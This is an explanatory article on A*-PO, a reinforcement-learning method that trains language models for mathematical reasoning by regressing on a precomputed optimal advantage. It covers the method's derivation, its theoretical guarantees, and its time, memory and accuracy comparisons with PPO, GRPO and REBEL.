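# A*-PO: reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning by optimal advantage regression

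## What is A*-PO, and which costs was it meant to cut?

A*-PO is an algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers, a rule or another model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before training starts, A*-PO estimates how well the best attainable version of the model would do on each training problem. It then fits the model to those estimates by least squares, using one new answer per problem at each step. Brantley, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) as a way to teach models mathematical reasoning with fewer computing resources than the two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO. "PO" stands for policy optimization, and "A*" refers to the optimal advantage, not the A* search algorithm.

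### Training on answers that a rule can check

This kind of training became prominent with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a model that had only learned to predict text. They skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions. Instead, they let the model write its own reasoning and rewarded it when the final answer was right, without grading the reasoning itself. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

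The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint (2025) describes a reward for mathematics that is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. (A second reward covered formatting.) Checking an answer this way takes little computation, and the DeepSeek team found the score harder to exploit than those of a neural network trained as a judge. Producing the answers takes much more computation. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) long, a limit the team later doubled.

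The policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. A rollout is one complete generated answer. The value of a policy on a prompt is its expected reward on that prompt, which for a 0-or-1 reward is its chance of solving the problem. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus that value, so it measures how much better the answer did than the policy does on average.

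Training normally penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, the reference policy π_ref. Without this penalty, the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward or lose existing abilities. The drift is measured by KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from the trained policy π. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem half the time, and training doubles the probability of every correct answer, so that the trained policy always solves it. The KL divergence is then ln 2, or about 0.69. The KL-regularised objective is expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, the always-correct policy scores 1 − 0.069, or about 0.93.

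The optimal value V*(x) is the highest score any policy can reach on that objective for prompt x, and the optimal advantage A*(x,y) is the reward of answer y minus V*(x). Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It can be far higher than the accuracy of a single try. For example, a model that solves a problem 25% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

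### Why PPO and GRPO keep estimating a moving number

The simplest RL update samples an answer and changes the model's weights to make that answer more or less likely, in proportion to a multiplier. The reward itself could be the multiplier, but the updates would be noisy. To reduce the noise, PPO and GRPO subtract a baseline from the reward, which is an estimate of the average reward the current policy would get on that prompt.

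If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, a baseline of 0.25 gives each correct answer a multiplier of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the multipliers average zero over many answers. If training then raises the success rate to 75%, the right baseline becomes 0.75, which gives correct answers +0.25 and wrong ones −0.75. The old baseline would still give correct answers +0.75, though they now make up three in four, and wrong ones only −0.25. The average squared multiplier would be 0.44 instead of 0.19, which means considerably more noise per sample if right and wrong answers move the weights by similar amounts before the multiplier is applied.

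However, a stale baseline wastes samples without biasing the update. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, point out that when the answers come from the current policy, the baseline's contribution to the update averages out to zero, whatever the baseline is. But every update changes the policy, and with it the value that the baseline is supposed to track, so the baseline has to be re-estimated throughout training. This adds computation to both PPO and GRPO, in different ways.

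PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, 2017) trains a second network, the critic, which reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. PPO compares this prediction with the actual outcome to compute an advantage for each token. The critic is usually about as large as the policy and needs its own training updates. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) count four large networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model. A verifiable reward removes the need for the reward model, leaving three. Gao, Chang and colleagues also find it odd that the field fine-tunes models with billions of parameters using an algorithm built to train two-layer networks from scratch on control tasks.

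Long reasoning also makes the critic's task harder, because the critic has to predict the final result from a partial answer that the model may later revise or contradict. PPO is sensitive to its settings, too. In the DeepSeek team's comparison on competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default value for one parameter of the advantage calculation, and nearly caught up after tuning. The case against PPO in *DeepSeek-R1* is therefore mostly that it takes more memory, computation and tuning.

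*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which removes the critic and so doesn't need to train a second network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and three answers out of four are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73.

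GRPO needs extra computation because it samples several answers, or rollouts, for each question. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 per question, the R1 team 16, and Brantley and colleagues used two when they ran GRPO for comparison. Long answers are slow to generate because the model writes them token by token, and the policy update then has to process all of them. Smaller groups reduce this work but are more likely to give no reward signal, which happens when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, so that none differs from the mean. For a problem with a 75% success rate, that happens to 62.5% of groups of two, but only about 1% of groups of 16.

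### A target that stays still

A*-PO replaces the current policy's value, which changes during training, with a fixed value, V*. V* stays fixed because it depends only on the prompt, the reward, β and the reference policy. It has a closed form based on an average over the reference policy's answers, so A*-PO can estimate it by sampling before the first update. After that, training needs neither a critic nor a group of answers for each prompt.

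A*-PO moves some of the computation to before training. In the published experiments, it first draws eight answers per problem from the reference policy. These answers need no gradient computation, and fast generation software can produce them in parallel, so they take fewer resources than rollouts during training. Counting these answers, A*-PO generates fewer than GRPO with groups of 16 from the first pass through the problems (nine per problem against 16). Against GRPO with groups of two, it generates fewer only after the eighth pass, and any earlier saving has to come from the lighter updates and more efficient generation. The main claim is that A*-PO runs up to twice as fast as the baselines and uses over 30% less peak memory.

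### Who made it

The paper has seven authors: Kianté Brantley of Harvard, Mingyu Chen and Xuezhou Zhang of Boston University, Zhaolin Gao and Wen Sun of Cornell, and Jason D. Lee and Wenhao Zhan of Princeton. They are listed alphabetically, so the customary citation "Brantley et al." does not mark a lead author. The correspondence addresses are those of Chen, Gao and Zhan. Brantley and colleagues posted the paper on 27 May 2025, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it as a poster that year. In July, Gao (2025) published a plainer account under the same title on the website of Harvard's Kempner Institute.

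### Where the ideas came from

Most of A*-PO's components already existed. Most of its forerunners use the known identity that, for the best policy on the KL-regularised objective, β times the log-ratio ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals the reward minus V*(x). This makes it possible to train a policy by regression, adjusting it until the two sides match. However, V*(x) is unknown, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle this.

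REBEL (Gao and colleagues, 2024) samples two answers to one prompt and regresses the difference between their rewards. The unknown term cancels because it depends on the prompt but not on the answer. REBEL therefore avoids both the critic and PPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. But it needs two answers per prompt and has to process them together, which takes memory. It also measures the log-ratio against the current policy, which changes at every iteration. Harvard CS 2824's lecture slides *Regressing Rewards* (2026) present A*-PO as REBEL's direct successor, and five of the seven A*-PO authors also worked on REBEL. A*-PO keeps the squared loss but fixes the reference policy, and it needs no pairs because it estimates the term that REBEL cancels.

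Three other methods from 2024 train a network to supply the missing value. The closest to A*-PO is DRO (Direct Reward Optimisation), which Richemond and colleagues designed for stored data such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. Its loss is almost the same as A*-PO's, and the paper gives the closed form for V*, but DRO still learns the value with a second network alongside the policy. Because DRO's answers come from an older or unknown model, removing the value term would bias the update as well as make it noisier. A*-PO replaces the network with an average over samples and trains on fresh answers from the current policy.

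OREO and DQO work at the level of single tokens. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, argue that the correctness of a long solution often depends on a few key tokens, so a method should be able to identify them. OREO therefore trains a value network that rates every partial answer, and the same network can later guide a search for better solutions. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, make a similar case for DQO and show that it reduces to DRO if a whole answer is treated as a single action. Like both OREO and DQO, A*-PO regresses log-ratios, but it does not use a value network.

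A*-PO treats the whole answer as one action, so a sound first step gets the same correction as the mistake that ruined the solution. GRPO has the same weakness when it scores only final answers, which is how the R1 team used it. A*-PO therefore loses nothing here relative to that form of GRPO, but it assigns credit less finely than PPO or OREO in exchange for using fewer computing resources.

*Q#* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the idea of a fixed target. It appeared three months before A*-PO, and Brantley, Gao and Sun were among its authors. It applies the closed form to partial answers, crediting the formula to earlier work, and contrasts its fixed target with PPO's, which "keeps changing" during training. Q# trains a separate, often much smaller network to predict how the reference model's attempts will turn out, then uses those predictions to steer the language model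 as it writes, without changing that model's weights. In one experiment, a network of 1 billion parameters guided a model of 70 billion. A*-PO keeps the fixed target but trains the language model's own weights, so no extra network has to run after training.

The oldest precursor of A*-PO comes from imitation learning, where a system learns from an expert. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proposed AggreVaTe, in which the learner follows its own current policy, tries an action at a random moment, and observes how much cost the expert would incur from there on. Training then favours actions that keep this cost low. Brantley and colleagues describe this as maximising the expert's advantage and name it as the motivation for their own regression target. A*-PO also judges an answer against a better policy than the learner's own, but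 it replaces the expert with the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective, whose value it estimates from the reference model's sampled answers.

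## How does A*-PO work, and what has been proved about it?

A*-PO starts from a known formula for the best policy on the KL-regularised objective. That policy, π*, gives each answer the probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)].

E_ref is the average over the reference policy's answers to prompt x, and dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a 0-or-1 reward, π* multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and the probability of every wrong answer by a smaller factor. This moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones but keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers the same as in the reference policy.

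### Estimating V* before training

As Zhang (2026) shows in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, the score of any policy π on the objective can be rewritten as β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the highest possible score is the first term alone:

V*(x) = β ln E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)].

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* then gives the identity that A*-PO uses for its regression:

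β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V*(x) = A*(x,y).

V* is the score of a policy that nobody has yet, but its formula averages over answers from the reference policy. That policy is available from the start, so V* can be estimated by sampling from it.

The closed form has one condition, that generation is deterministic, as Gao states in the Kempner Institute account. This means the text so far and the next token fully determine the model's next input. Ordinary text generation meets this condition, but a model that calls tools with random outputs may not. Zhang notes that the formula can then reweight tool results the model doesn't control, and that there may be no policy that reaches the target.

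### The two stages

In stage 1, A*-PO draws N answers per training problem from the reference policy, scores them, and replaces the average in the formula with the sample average. For a 0-or-1 reward, only the share of correct answers p̂ matters, and the estimate is

V̂(x) = β ln(1 − p̂ + p̂ · exp(1/β)).

The published experiments used N = 8, so V̂ could take only nine values. Users can drop problems on which all N answers were wrong, although Brantley and colleagues kept them in their main comparison.

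In stage 2, A*-PO repeatedly takes a batch of problems, generates one answer to each from the current policy, and takes gradient steps to reduce the squared error

(β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − V̂(x)))².

This stage needs no critic or group of answers. It also has no clipping, so the only restraint on the policy is the log-ratio, which ties it to the reference policy.

If V̂ equals V*, π* has zero error on every answer, so it minimises the loss whichever policy generated the answers. Zhang proves that no other policy reaches zero loss if the data cover every possible answer and the model can represent π*. This is why one answer per problem can be enough in stage 2. But V̂ has to come from separate samples, because if it were computed from that same answer, it would equal the answer's reward and the advantage would always be zero.

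### One problem, worked through

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem in two of eight attempts, and its true success rate is also 25%. With β = 1/2, exp(1/β) is about 7.39, so V* = ½ ln(0.75 + 0.25 × 7.39), or about 0.477. A correct answer has an optimal advantage of 1 − 0.477 = +0.523, and a wrong one has −0.477. Dividing these advantages by β and exponentiating gives the change in probability under π*, which makes each correct answer about 2.84 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.385 times as likely. π* therefore solves the problem about 71% of the time.

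V* is lower than 0.71 because the objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Here the KL divergence is about 0.47, and the penalty is half of that.

The answer depends heavily on β:

| β | V* | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Success rate of π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.250 | +0.750 | −0.250 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.357 | +0.643 | −0.357 | 48% |
| 1/2 | 0.477 | +0.523 | −0.477 | 71% |
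| 1/8 | 0.827 | +0.173 | −0.827 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | +0.001 | −0.999 | Almost 100% |

For large β, V* approaches the reference policy's average reward, because the penalty for departing from that policy is too large. For small β, it approaches the highest reward available, which is 1 for any problem the reference policy can solve. The estimate V̂ behaves the same way. At small β, it is close to 1 if any of the N answers was correct and 0 if none was.

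With eight answers, V̂ is only a rough estimate. For a problem with a true success rate of 25% and β = 1/2, V̂ averages about 0.44 instead of the true value of 0.477, because the logarithm of a sample average is biased downwards. Its standard deviation is about 0.21. How much these errors matter depends on how V̂ is used in training.

### Two values of β

The derivation uses a single β, but the published experiments use β1 = 1/2 in stage 1 and β2 = 0.001 in stage 2. Brantley and colleagues explain that the larger value gives a smoother estimate of V*, while the smaller one lets the model move further from the reference policy to increase its reward. Each choice makes sense on its own. Using 0.001 in stage 1 would make V̂ jump from 0 to 0.998 as soon as one answer in eight was correct, and using 1/2 in stage 2 would give the example a target policy that still failed 29% of the time.

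However, the two stages are no longer consistent. In the example, stage 2 fits 0.001 times the log-ratio of a correct answer to 0.523, so the target log-ratio is about +523. For a wrong answer it is about −477. No policy can meet these targets on all answers. Correct answers start with a total probability of one quarter, so even a policy that is always right multiplies that total by only four, a log-ratio of about 1.39. The loss therefore can't reach zero, and the argument that π* is its minimiser no longer applies exactly.

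### What one update does

The gradient offers another way to justify the method. Write s(y) for the gradient of ln π(y|x), the direction in which to change the weights to make answer y more likely. With the sampled answers held fixed, the gradient of the expected loss is

−2β · E[(r(x,y) − V̂(x) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) · s(y)].

When the answers are sampled from π itself, s(y) averages to zero, because making some answers more likely must make others less likely. V̂ doesn't depend on the answer, so it drops out of the average, leaving −2β times the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, with β2 as its β. On such answers, A*-PO is therefore REINFORCE with a small KL penalty and V̂ as its baseline. REINFORCE is the simple sample-and-reweight update that PPO and GRPO build on.

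Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) published this calculation in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, two months before A*-PO appeared. Their method, AGRO, uses a similar squared loss but calculates its baseline from several answers to the same prompt. They also tested the equivalence by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics. With fresh answers, the squared loss and the ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient performed about equally well, as expected. Brantley and colleagues use the same cancellation in an appendix, for a simple class of policies.

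This makes the mismatch between β1 and β2 much less serious. In the example, the optimal policy for β = 0.001 almost always solves the problem. Every answer misses its target by the same 0.52, so the expected update on fresh answers is zero even though the squared error is about 0.27. The size of the loss is therefore a poor measure of how well the policy is doing.

It also weakens a contrast Brantley and colleagues draw between A*-PO and methods that follow the current policy's advantage. On fresh answers, using V* instead of the current policy's value affects only the noise, as with the stale baselines discussed earlier.

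A baseline of 0.477 is a reasonable compromise in this respect. When the model solves the example problem 25% of the time, the average squared multiplier is 0.24, compared with 0.19 for a perfectly updated baseline (ignoring the tiny KL term). At a 75% success rate it is 0.26, well below the 0.44 of the stale baseline in the earlier example. V̂ works because it starts above the model's success rate, which then rises past it. It does worst on problems the model has mastered, where every answer still gets a push of about +0.52. This push averages out over many samples but adds noise to each update. GRPO's group average would give no push.

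### When the answers are slightly out of date

The cancellation is exact for only half of the updates. Brantley and colleagues generate 256 answers at a time and train on them in two batches of 128. The first update changes the policy, so the answers in the second batch come from a slightly older policy and s(y) no longer averages exactly to zero. According to Zhang, the resulting bias is the error in V̂ times the average of s(y).

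Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that if the answers come from another policy and the update doesn't reweight them to compensate, the optimal policy is a fixed point of the update only if the baseline at that policy equals V*. In the example, V* is 0.999 when β2 = 0.001, so a V̂ of 0.477 is about 0.52 too low.

A baseline that is too low makes every sampled answer a little more likely, right or wrong. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline on purpose amounts to adding some imitation of the sampled answers, which makes the policy less likely to produce answers the data don't cover. The direction of the bias in A*-PO is therefore fairly harmless, and the bias should be small because the policy has moved by only one step. It could matter more with answers sampled much earlier.

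The squared loss has an advantage over REINFORCE when training on old answers, meaning those sampled from an earlier policy. In a small example by Tang and colleagues, all the training answers came from the reference policy. Their squared loss converged to the optimal policy, while a KL-regularised policy gradient without reweighting did not. A*-PO as published makes little use of this property, but a later method, OAPL, reuses the loss to train on old answers.

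### The main guarantee

Theorem 1 of Brantley and colleagues bounds how far A*-PO's average accuracy can fall short of π*. It covers a more general version of the algorithm, which sees one prompt and one answer per iteration and may choose its policy at random from a distribution q_t. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The set of policies the model can represent includes π*.
- β times the log-ratio never exceeds a constant C in size, for any policy in that set.
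- The reference policy solves every prompt with probability at least v_ref, which is greater than zero.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward of π* minus the average expected reward of the policies over T iterations is at most a constant times

(D · Reg(T) / (Tβ²))^(1/4) + (D · C² · ln(1/δ) / (Tβ²))^(1/4) + (M² · D · ln(|X|/δ) / N)^(1/4),

where M is the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/v_ref, and |X| is the number of training prompts. Reg(T) is the regret, meaning how much more loss the algorithm accumulates than the best fixed policy would have. D is the decoupling coefficient, which measures how well errors on one policy's answers reveal errors on another's.

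The proof first bounds the error in V̂, which shrinks as N grows. When V̂ is accurate, π* has almost no loss, so an algorithm with low regret must also have a low average loss, and its policies must be close to π* in KL divergence. The proof then applies a standard inequality to derive a bound on the difference in accuracy from this closeness.

The rates are slow. Halving the last term takes 16 times as many reference answers. The first term depends on the algorithm's regret, which usually grows with the square root of T even for a good algorithm. The term therefore falls only as T^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as many iterations.

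Brantley and colleagues point out that the theorem holds without deliberate exploration, such as a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. Ordinary sampling is enough because the reference policy already solves every prompt some of the time. The constant v_ref also keeps the bound from becoming enormous. Without it, M would be exp(1/β) − 1, which is about e^1000 at β = 0.001. Unlike many proofs for PPO-style methods, the analysis doesn't assume that the model can represent the improved version of every policy it might pass through.

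### How much the guarantee covers

The bound compares the learned policy with π*, which solves the example problem only 71% of the time at β = 1/2. A smaller β raises π*'s success rate but weakens the bound. Reducing β from 1/2 to 0.001 multiplies the bound's first two terms by about 22 if everything else stays the same.

At the published settings, the bound is too loose to be informative. Accuracies can differ by at most 1, but with eight answers per prompt, the bound's last term alone is about 2.8 at β = 1/2 and 4.9 at β = 0.001. These figures assume that C, D and the unspecified constant all equal 1, with δ = 0.05, v_ref = 0.05 and 7,500 training prompts. The theorem is better read as showing that the gap eventually shrinks at a polynomial rate than as explaining the results with eight samples.

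A*-PO's eight attempts per problem are also often too few to show that a problem meets the assumption about v_ref. Brantley and colleagues call the assumption realistic, noting that a policy with a 5% success rate has a better than 90% chance of solving a problem at least once in 50 attempts. But at that success rate, all eight attempts fail about 66% of the time. V̂ is then 0, although V* at β = 1/2 is 0.14. If the user filters out problems with no correct answers, training loses about two-thirds of the problems at this level, even though they meet the assumption. If the user keeps them, wrong answers have almost no effect and the model learns only when it succeeds.

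Assuming a bounded log-ratio is also restrictive. Cao and colleagues use a condition of the same form and note that π* always satisfies it, but that a typical set of language-model policies might not.

Theorem 1 concerns the average over all iterations, so it doesn't guarantee that the final model is good. For log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from the normalising term, Brantley and colleagues prove that the final policy itself approaches π*, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. This result requires the Fisher information matrix to stay full-rank throughout training. The matrix measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to each direction of change in the parameters, and full rank means that every direction has some effect.

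Theorem 1 assumes a single β. With β1 = 1/2 and β2 = 0.001, the error in V̂ no longer vanishes as N grows, and the proof's claim that π* has almost no loss fails. The log-linear proof tolerates errors in V̂ better because V̂ cancels from its expected gradient, but it assumes a fresh answer at every step and a far simpler model than a neural network. The best theoretical support for the algorithm as actually run is therefore the gradient calculation, which shows that A*-PO moves the policy in the right direction on fresh answers, but not how quickly or reliably it converges.

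## What did the experiments show, and how much compute was saved?

In three experiments by Brantley and colleagues, A*-PO took roughly half as long to train as GRPO and reached about the same accuracy, with almost the same memory use. The evidence for its efficiency comes from these experiments, because the proofs don't estimate training time.

### The set-up

The first two experiments trained the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One used GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 grade-school word problems, and the other used 7,500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. Answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long. Each run used four Nvidia H100 GPUs and made 25 passes through the problems.

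The third experiment tested long reasoning, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. It started from a 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and it used eight H100s. Brantley and colleagues trained on only 5,000 problems, drawn at random from the OpenR1 collection, because the full set required too much compute for academic hardware.

The experiments compared A*-PO with PPO, GRPO and REBEL. PPO's critic was as large as the policy, while GRPO and REBEL sampled two answers per problem. All four methods used the same batch size and policy learning rate. Brantley and colleagues left out RLOO, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers in the group, because REBEL had beaten it in earlier work. Including RLOO would have helped to show how much A*-PO's precomputed baseline adds, since A*-PO's update is close to REINFORCE.

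### Time and memory

The table gives the main results on MATH. The hours for A*-PO include stage 1. Memory is the peak share of GPU memory used while computing gradients, KL is the divergence from the reference policy, and MATH500 is the percentage correct on 500 test problems.

| Model | Method | Hours | Memory (%) | KL | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO | 10.84 | 42.64 | 0.151 | 57.0 |
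| | GRPO | 15.01 | 42.19 | 0.091 | 58.0 |
| | REBEL | 10.33 | 63.34 | 0.098 | 57.8 |
| | A*-PO | 6.92 | 41.59 | 0.069 | 57.8 |
| 3B | PPO | 13.59 | 54.95 | 0.111 | 65.8 |
| | GRPO | 18.26 | 49.75 | 0.102 | 66.0 |
| | REBEL | 12.88 | 74.32 | 0.099 | 67.0 |
| | A*-PO | 8.78 | 49.28 | 0.082 | 66.2 |
| 7B | PPO | 20.53 | 92.81 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
| | GRPO | 20.15 | 77.82 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| | REBEL | 14.67 | 98.77 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
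| | A*-PO | 11.01 | 76.57 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

A*-PO was 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as GRPO, 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as PPO, and 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as REBEL. In the long-context experiment it took 49 hours, compared with 90 for GRPO and 88 for PPO. It saved about 330 GPU-hours over GRPO there, and about 37 in the 7B run on MATH. The claim of "up to 2×" is fair. However, the advantage over GRPO and REBEL was smallest at 7B, and three model sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep shrinking in larger models.

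The hours reported for MATH are the time taken for 25 passes through the data, not the time needed to reach a given accuracy. The comparison is reasonable because the methods finished at similar accuracy, but a method that levelled off early could have stopped sooner.

In the MATH results, the claim of over 30% less peak memory holds only against REBEL at 1.5B and 3B, where A*-PO saves 34%. At 7B the saving against REBEL is 22%. Against PPO the saving grows from 2% at 1.5B to 17% at 7B, and against GRPO it is under 2% at every size. A*-PO saves little against GRPO because neither has a critic and, in these runs, both computed gradients for one answer at a time. REBEL, which processes answers in pairs, ran out of memory in the long-context experiment.

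### Counting the answers

Two answers per problem is an unusually small group for GRPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 or 16 as the usual choice. The following counts per problem are arithmetic from the published settings, with a group of eight added for comparison:

| Method | Generated, 1 pass | Used for gradients, 1 pass | Generated, 25 passes | Used for gradients, 25 passes |
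|---|---|---|---|---|
| A*-PO | 9 | 1 | 33 | 25 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 2 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 8 | 8 | 200 | 200 |

Over 25 passes, A*-PO generated 34% fewer answers than GRPO with groups of two and computed gradients for half as many. If every answer took the same time to generate and process, A*-PO could be at most twice as fast. The measured speedups were slightly higher, at 2.2 times for the 1.5B model and 2.1 times for the 3B model, so the answers probably differed in length or GRPO had some other overhead. PPO normally needs only one answer per problem on each pass, or 25 in total, which is fewer than A*-PO generated. A*-PO's advantage over PPO therefore comes from having no critic to train.

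In a single pass over the training problems, A*-PO saves no generation. It generates nine answers per problem, eight of them in stage 1, while GRPO with groups of eight generates eight. But A*-PO still computes gradients for only one answer per problem. It is therefore best suited to training that makes many passes over the same problems, or where gradients take the largest share of the compute.

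### Was GRPO with groups of two a fair baseline?

GRPO gets no training signal from a pair of answers that are both right or both wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, exactly one of the two answers is right with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A group of eight answers gives a signal 99% of the time when p is 50%, but only about a third of the time when p is 5%. Using solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

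A*-PO wastes some answers too: wrong ones on problems where all eight reference answers were wrong, and right ones where all eight were right.

Groups of two can work well despite the wasted pairs. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO with two answers per problem kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, while using 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. They argue that GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between right and wrong answers, so it doesn't need an accurate average reward for each problem. This suggests that Brantley and colleagues compared A*-PO with an efficient version of GRPO, and that the speed-up would have been larger against GRPO with the usual group sizes.

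Other results are less favourable to small groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that training a 1.5B model was noisier with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares groups of 4 to 32 on 7B models. Models trained with the largest groups learned most from a given number of problems, but small groups were preferable when compute was scarce. GRPO with larger groups might therefore have scored higher than the version in the A*-PO experiments, while using more compute. Settling this would require comparing accuracy across several group sizes at equal compute.

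### Was the accuracy as good?

At 7B, A*-PO had the highest MATH500 score, 1.6 points above REBEL, or eight questions out of 500. The sampling error of a single score at this level is about 1.9 points, and the tables have no error bars or repeated training runs. GRPO scored slightly higher than A*-PO at 1.5B, and REBEL did at 3B.

Brantley and colleagues also tested the MATH-trained models on three other benchmarks: Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). They describe A*-PO as consistently best or second-best, which is true of 11 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model size; it came third on OlympiadBench at 3B. REBEL was best or joint best in seven of the 12, and A*-PO in two. Averaged over the four benchmarks, A*-PO beat PPO by 1.1 to 1.6 points at every size and was within 1.2 points of GRPO and REBEL. The results better support the claim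 that A*-PO reaches similar accuracy in less time than the claim that it reaches higher accuracy.

The long-context experiment tested models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two high-school competitions, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each of the four editions had 30 problems, and each model answered every problem 32 times. A*-PO averaged 21.57% correct, PPO 21.52% and GRPO 20.97%, up from 15.21% for the starting model. A*-PO got only two more answers right than PPO, out of 3,840.

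PPO did better than A*-PO and GRPO on Pass@32, solving 66 of the 120 problems at least once (55.00%), compared with 61 for A*-PO (50.83%) and 59 for GRPO (49.17%). A*-PO may therefore have kept a narrower range of solutions than PPO. PPO's training included a small bonus for varied output and A*-PO's did not, but GRPO's also included one, and GRPO solved fewer problems than A*-PO. The five-problem difference between PPO and A*-PO could also be chance, since there were no repeated runs.

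Scores on small tests like these are unstable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the accuracy of nine models varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Brantley and colleagues averaged over 32 answers on the competitions, which removes much of this noise but doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

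The paper also includes three answers from the 7B model before and after training, as examples of the model learning to check its work, set subgoals and abandon failing approaches. The last example, however, ends with a wrong answer. The problem is to maximize a product involving four complex numbers of length 1 that sum to zero. Such numbers always form two opposite pairs, which makes the product 0. The trained model found 0, rejected it as not the maximum, and answered 16.

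### The trouble with Qwen2.5 and old benchmarks

All the models in these experiments belong to the Qwen family, whose training data may have included some of the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of a problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the A*-PO experiments, did so for 21% of MATH500 and 34% of a set of AMC problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, reproduced 4% and 0%.

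This matters because scores on contaminated tests can rise after almost any kind of training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model related to those used here. Random rewards raised its MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

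Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three candidates: memorised test problems, a side effect of clipping that strengthens the model's existing habits, and the general strength of the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the first explanation. In its tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B could complete problems from memory, while Llama and OLMo did not show this effect.

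All four methods in the A*-PO experiments started from the same models, so contamination doesn't obviously favour one of them. But contamination does make similar MATH500 scores weaker evidence that the methods train models equally well, since even a useless reward can produce much of the gain. The measurements of time and memory are largely unaffected.

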